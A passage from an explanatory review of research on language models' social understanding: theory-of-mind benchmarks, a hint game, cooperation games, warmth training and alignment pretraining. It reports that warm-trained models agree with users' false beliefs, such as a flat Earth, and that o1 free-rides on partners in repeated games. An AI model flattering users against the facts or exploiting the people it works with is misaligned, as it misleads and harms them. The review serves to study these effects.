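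Training that improves a model's explanations of social situations doesn't necessarily improve its conversation. GPT-4.1 judged that the preference-trained models more often noticed roles, politeness and what suits the occasion. Yet Shaikh and colleagues found that the same kind of training made some models check less often that they had understood. A model could explain why the colleague joked about the gym and still never ask a user what he meant by an ambiguous message.

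### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning training mostly uses mathematics and programming, and it is disputed whether the habit of working things out carries over to understanding people.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four that answer directly, on three theory-of-mind tests. HiToM is the most puzzle-like of the three. In one of its stories, five people enter a bathroom with a green pepper in a blue suitcase. They leave one by one, and some move the pepper before leaving. The easiest question is where the pepper really is, and the hardest are fourth-order questions about people's beliefs. The model chooses its answer from 15 containers.

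ToMATO uses conversations between characters who have hidden thoughts and feelings, and ToMBench covers a wider range of mental states in short stories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 54.7 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 74.7 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
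| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.9 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.8 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 48.1 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 68.0 | 71.4 | 77.5 |

In every pairing, the reasoning model did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO, while results on HiToM were mixed. The Qwen3 rows are the cleanest comparison because the same model answered with reasoning on and off. GPT-4o and o3 are separate models that may differ in much besides reasoning.

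On ToMBench, the clearest gains were on questions about beliefs. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 66 to 83 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 per cent against 81 for V3. On questions about desires, R1 did slightly worse than V3. A plausible reason is that a model can often work out a belief from who saw what, whereas a desire may depend on a hint that more reasoning does not make clearer.

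Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning harms performance on hard social questions. R1's wrong answers on HiToM were mostly very long, and it got 20 per cent of fourth-order questions right, compared with 61 per cent for V3. When the researchers raised o3's reasoning setting from the lowest level to the highest, its HiToM score fell from 83.8 per cent to 69.3 per cent.

A more mundane explanation is that some models reached their output limit before giving an answer, which would presumably count as an error. The researchers limited every model's output to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) wherever they could adjust the limit. In English that is roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters, and R1's wrong answers peaked at between 8,000 and 10,000. If the limit also applied to o3, whose hidden reasoning normally counts towards it, more reasoning effort would have led to more unfinished answers.

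One of the paper's experiments fits this explanation. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1 to 70.6 per cent, compared with 55.8 without reasoning. So fairly long reasoning helped a great deal, as long as an answer followed. But Gong and colleagues describe the original runs in this experiment as having no limit on reasoning, so it is unclear whether the cap applied. In analysing long answers, they don't consider whether the answers were cut short. Hard questions also produce both long answers and wrong ones, so length needn't be the cause of the errors.

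Removing the 15 containers listed as answer options also raised R1's score from 54.9 to 69.1 per cent, but it lowered the score of Qwen3-8B with reasoning off from 55.7 to 51.0. Gong and colleagues found that reasoning models tried to justify each option in turn instead of following the story to its end. Justifying each option makes the reasoning longer, so shorter reasoning might account for part of R1's improvement.

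The ToMATO result is harder to dismiss. Limiting Qwen3-32B to 1,000 tokens of reasoning brought its score to 72.8 per cent, about the same as the 73.2 per cent it got without reasoning. Reasoning seems to add little for these conversations, even when the model finishes in time. But a difference of two or three points may be noise, since the same model's HiToM score without reasoning varies by six points between experiments in the paper.

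### More reliable answers

de Haan and colleagues found a benefit from reasoning in their altered false-belief stories.

Claude was the only model whose reasoning the researchers could switch off. On the 14 altered stories, Claude scored 71 per cent with reasoning and 50 per cent without. It failed the same four stories either way, all about things in plain view or behind something transparent. On the other ten, reasoning raised its score from 70 to 100 per cent. On the Strange Stories, reasoning made no overall difference.

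De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model more likely to find an answer it could already reach, and doesn't give it a new kind of social ability. The shoebox story fits this, since Claude without reasoning corrected itself as soon as somebody asked "Why?" The researchers suggest a direct test but didn't run it. They would sample many answers from the version without reasoning, and if the right one usually turned up among them, the ability was already there. Their evidence is thin because it comes from only 14 short stories.

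They also reproduce other researchers' results on FANToM, where a model has to get every question about a conversation right. GPT-4o did this for 11 per cent of the conversations, R1 for 38 per cent and o1-preview for 44 per cent. Raising o1's effort from low to high increased its score from 28 to 38 per cent, the opposite of what happened to o3 on HiToM. Greater reliability should help most on a test like this, because one wrong answer fails the whole conversation. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, never got above 2 per cent, so reasoning training alone isn't enough.

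### A game of hints

Most of these tests have a fixed story and a fixed answer. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a board game in which players must consider what others know. Alice and Bob share four secret words in a fixed order, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice receives a three-digit code, such as 2-3-4, and gives a hint for the word each digit refers to. She might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff" for jazz, thunder and plane.

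Bob knows the secret words and tries to work out the code from Alice's hints. Eve tries to work it out too, without knowing the words, but she sees every hint and, after each turn, the correct code. If "lightning" and "Zeus" have both stood for 3, she will suspect that the next hint about storms does too. Alice and Bob lose if Bob gets two codes wrong or Eve gets two right, and they win if they last eight turns. Alice therefore needs hints that Bob can understand because he knows the words, but that Eve will struggle to interpret.

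The researchers also interrupted the game with questions, one of which asked Alice to predict what Eve would guess. Eve got the code about 52 per cent of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and most of the other models predicted that she would get it on nearly every turn, even the first, when she had seen no earlier hints and had a 1 in 24 chance. Reminding the models that Eve didn't know the secret words made no real difference. Their mistake is much like that of the child who expects Sally to look in the box because the marble is there.

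Llama 3.1 70B, an older model without reasoning training, was the exception. It correctly answered that Eve could only guess on the first turn. Lupu and colleagues conclude that the newer reasoning models are significantly worse at theory of mind, but this depends on the scoring. Llama was less accurate than the others at predicting Eve's actual guesses. However, a model that always predicts that Eve will find the code will be right about half the time without considering her point of view, so its accuracy overstates how well it understands her. On two other questions, about beliefs that had turned out to be false, Llama was only slightly ahead under lenient scoring, and every model scored 10 per cent or less under strict scoring.

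Reasoning models did well in actual play. The researchers recorded ten games between human partners and replayed them with a model in Bob's place, using the human hints. A game stops after two misunderstandings, so ten games can produce at most 20.

| Who played Bob | Misunderstandings in ten games | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 12.7 | 6.6 |
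| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 4.7 |

Claude did nearly as well as the human partners, and Claude and R1 were the best at intercepting human hints when playing Eve. SimpleToM found models that correctly answered a direct question about what Mary knew but didn't use the answer. Claude showed the opposite pattern here, answering a direct question about Eve badly but playing well. However, Bob's job depends heavily on associating words, so a model may do it well without much reasoning about Eve, and ten games is a very small sample.

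The replays included a small model that other researchers had trained on theory-of-mind stories. It did no better than the Llama model it was built from, and probably slightly worse, both as Bob and as Eve. Training on such stories evidently doesn't always improve performance in a game with people.

### Reasoning and generosity

A model that accurately predicts what people will do may use this to help them or to take advantage of them. Li and Shirado (2025) studied this choice in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, using games that economists use to measure cooperation.

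In one game, each of four players starts with 100 points and can put any of them in a shared pot. The pot doubles and is split equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. A player who puts in all 100 adds 200 to the pot and gets back 50 of it, so she loses 50 whatever the others do. But each player ends up with 200 if everyone contributes everything, and only 100 if nobody contributes.

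| Model | Contributes without reasoning | Contributes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on) | 99% | 93% |

Reasoning was associated with less generosity in all four families, though Claude's drop in this game was small enough to be chance. When Claude simply had to divide money with someone else, it gave away 32 per cent with reasoning and 41 per cent without. DeepSeek-V3 was ungenerous even without reasoning. Other parts of training must therefore matter a lot, and reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model selfish.

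Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the decision in steps, and its rate of contributing fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent with 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". A step like that will lower contributions, so some of the drop may come from the content of the steps.

In a single game with strangers, keeping the points is the textbook answer for a player who cares only about her own score, so it isn't a failure to understand anyone. A model trained on problems with correct answers may treat the game as another such problem. The researchers then had groups of four models play ten rounds together, without telling them in advance that the game would repeat. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding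 on their contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

These models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and they played for points with no real value, usually without being able to communicate. An assistant that splits a restaurant bill for a group of friends has to satisfy users and follow instructions, so it might behave quite differently.

### Training a model to be warmer

OpenAI says it trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users, according to *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). Ibrahim and colleagues tested how training that changes only a model's manner affects its accuracy.

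The researchers took real conversations between people and chatbots and had a model rewrite the chatbots' replies to sound warmer. The instructions, given in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to keep all the facts but add things like empathy, reassurance and an informal tone. The researchers then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

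The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the original models'. The paper's summary mentions larger increases, of 10 to 30 points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent depending on the task, so even a seven-point rise is substantial.

The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user said.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm model |
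|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A mistaken belief | 11 points |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In the paper's illustration, a user who has been feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects him, while the warm model says it is very sorry he's feeling down and agrees that the Earth is flat.

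Several checks make it likely that warmth caused the extra errors. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these made about as many errors as the original models or fewer, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the result. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but nearly all the difference in errors remained after accounting for length. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed, except in the smallest model. The warm models had evidently become worse at telling people things they might not want to hear, without becoming less capable in general.

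This is odd, because the rewritten replies were supposed to keep the facts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth in human writing often goes with avoiding contradiction, as when people tell white lies to a struggling friend. A model trained to sound warm may also learn to tell white lies, which would fit Andreas's account of language models.

The instructions may have contributed, however, because they included "acknowledging and validating" the user's feelings, and validating someone's feelings is close to agreeing with them. Training that paired warm language with polite disagreement might avoid the problem. A good nurse is both kind and accurate, and these results don't show that a model can't be. But they do show that a developer who adjusts only the tone may also increase sycophancy, and that the usual capability tests won't reveal the increase.

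### Stories about AI in the training text

Models learn from text that includes a lot about AI, from HAL's murders to essays warning about literal-minded genies. All of this is relevant when a base model predicts what an AI would say.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of the text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against what people want from it, made the models noticeably more misaligned. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

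This is better evidence than a comparison between existing models, because the researchers controlled what went into the training text. But the added documents were synthetic, and the researchers increased their share of the text, so the result doesn't show how large an effect ordinary novels and film scripts have. The scores also measure good behavior rather than social skill, and a misaligned model may be socially skilled, as HAL is. To find out whether stories about clumsy robots make models clumsy, researchers would have to vary those stories in the training text and then test the models on things like irony and hurt feelings.

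Anthropic has tried to address the influence of such stories. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company says it wants the model to see itself as a new kind of entity, which can differ from the AI of stories and stereotypes. Testing whether this works would require training two versions of Claude that differ only in whether that passage was included, and comparing how they treat people.
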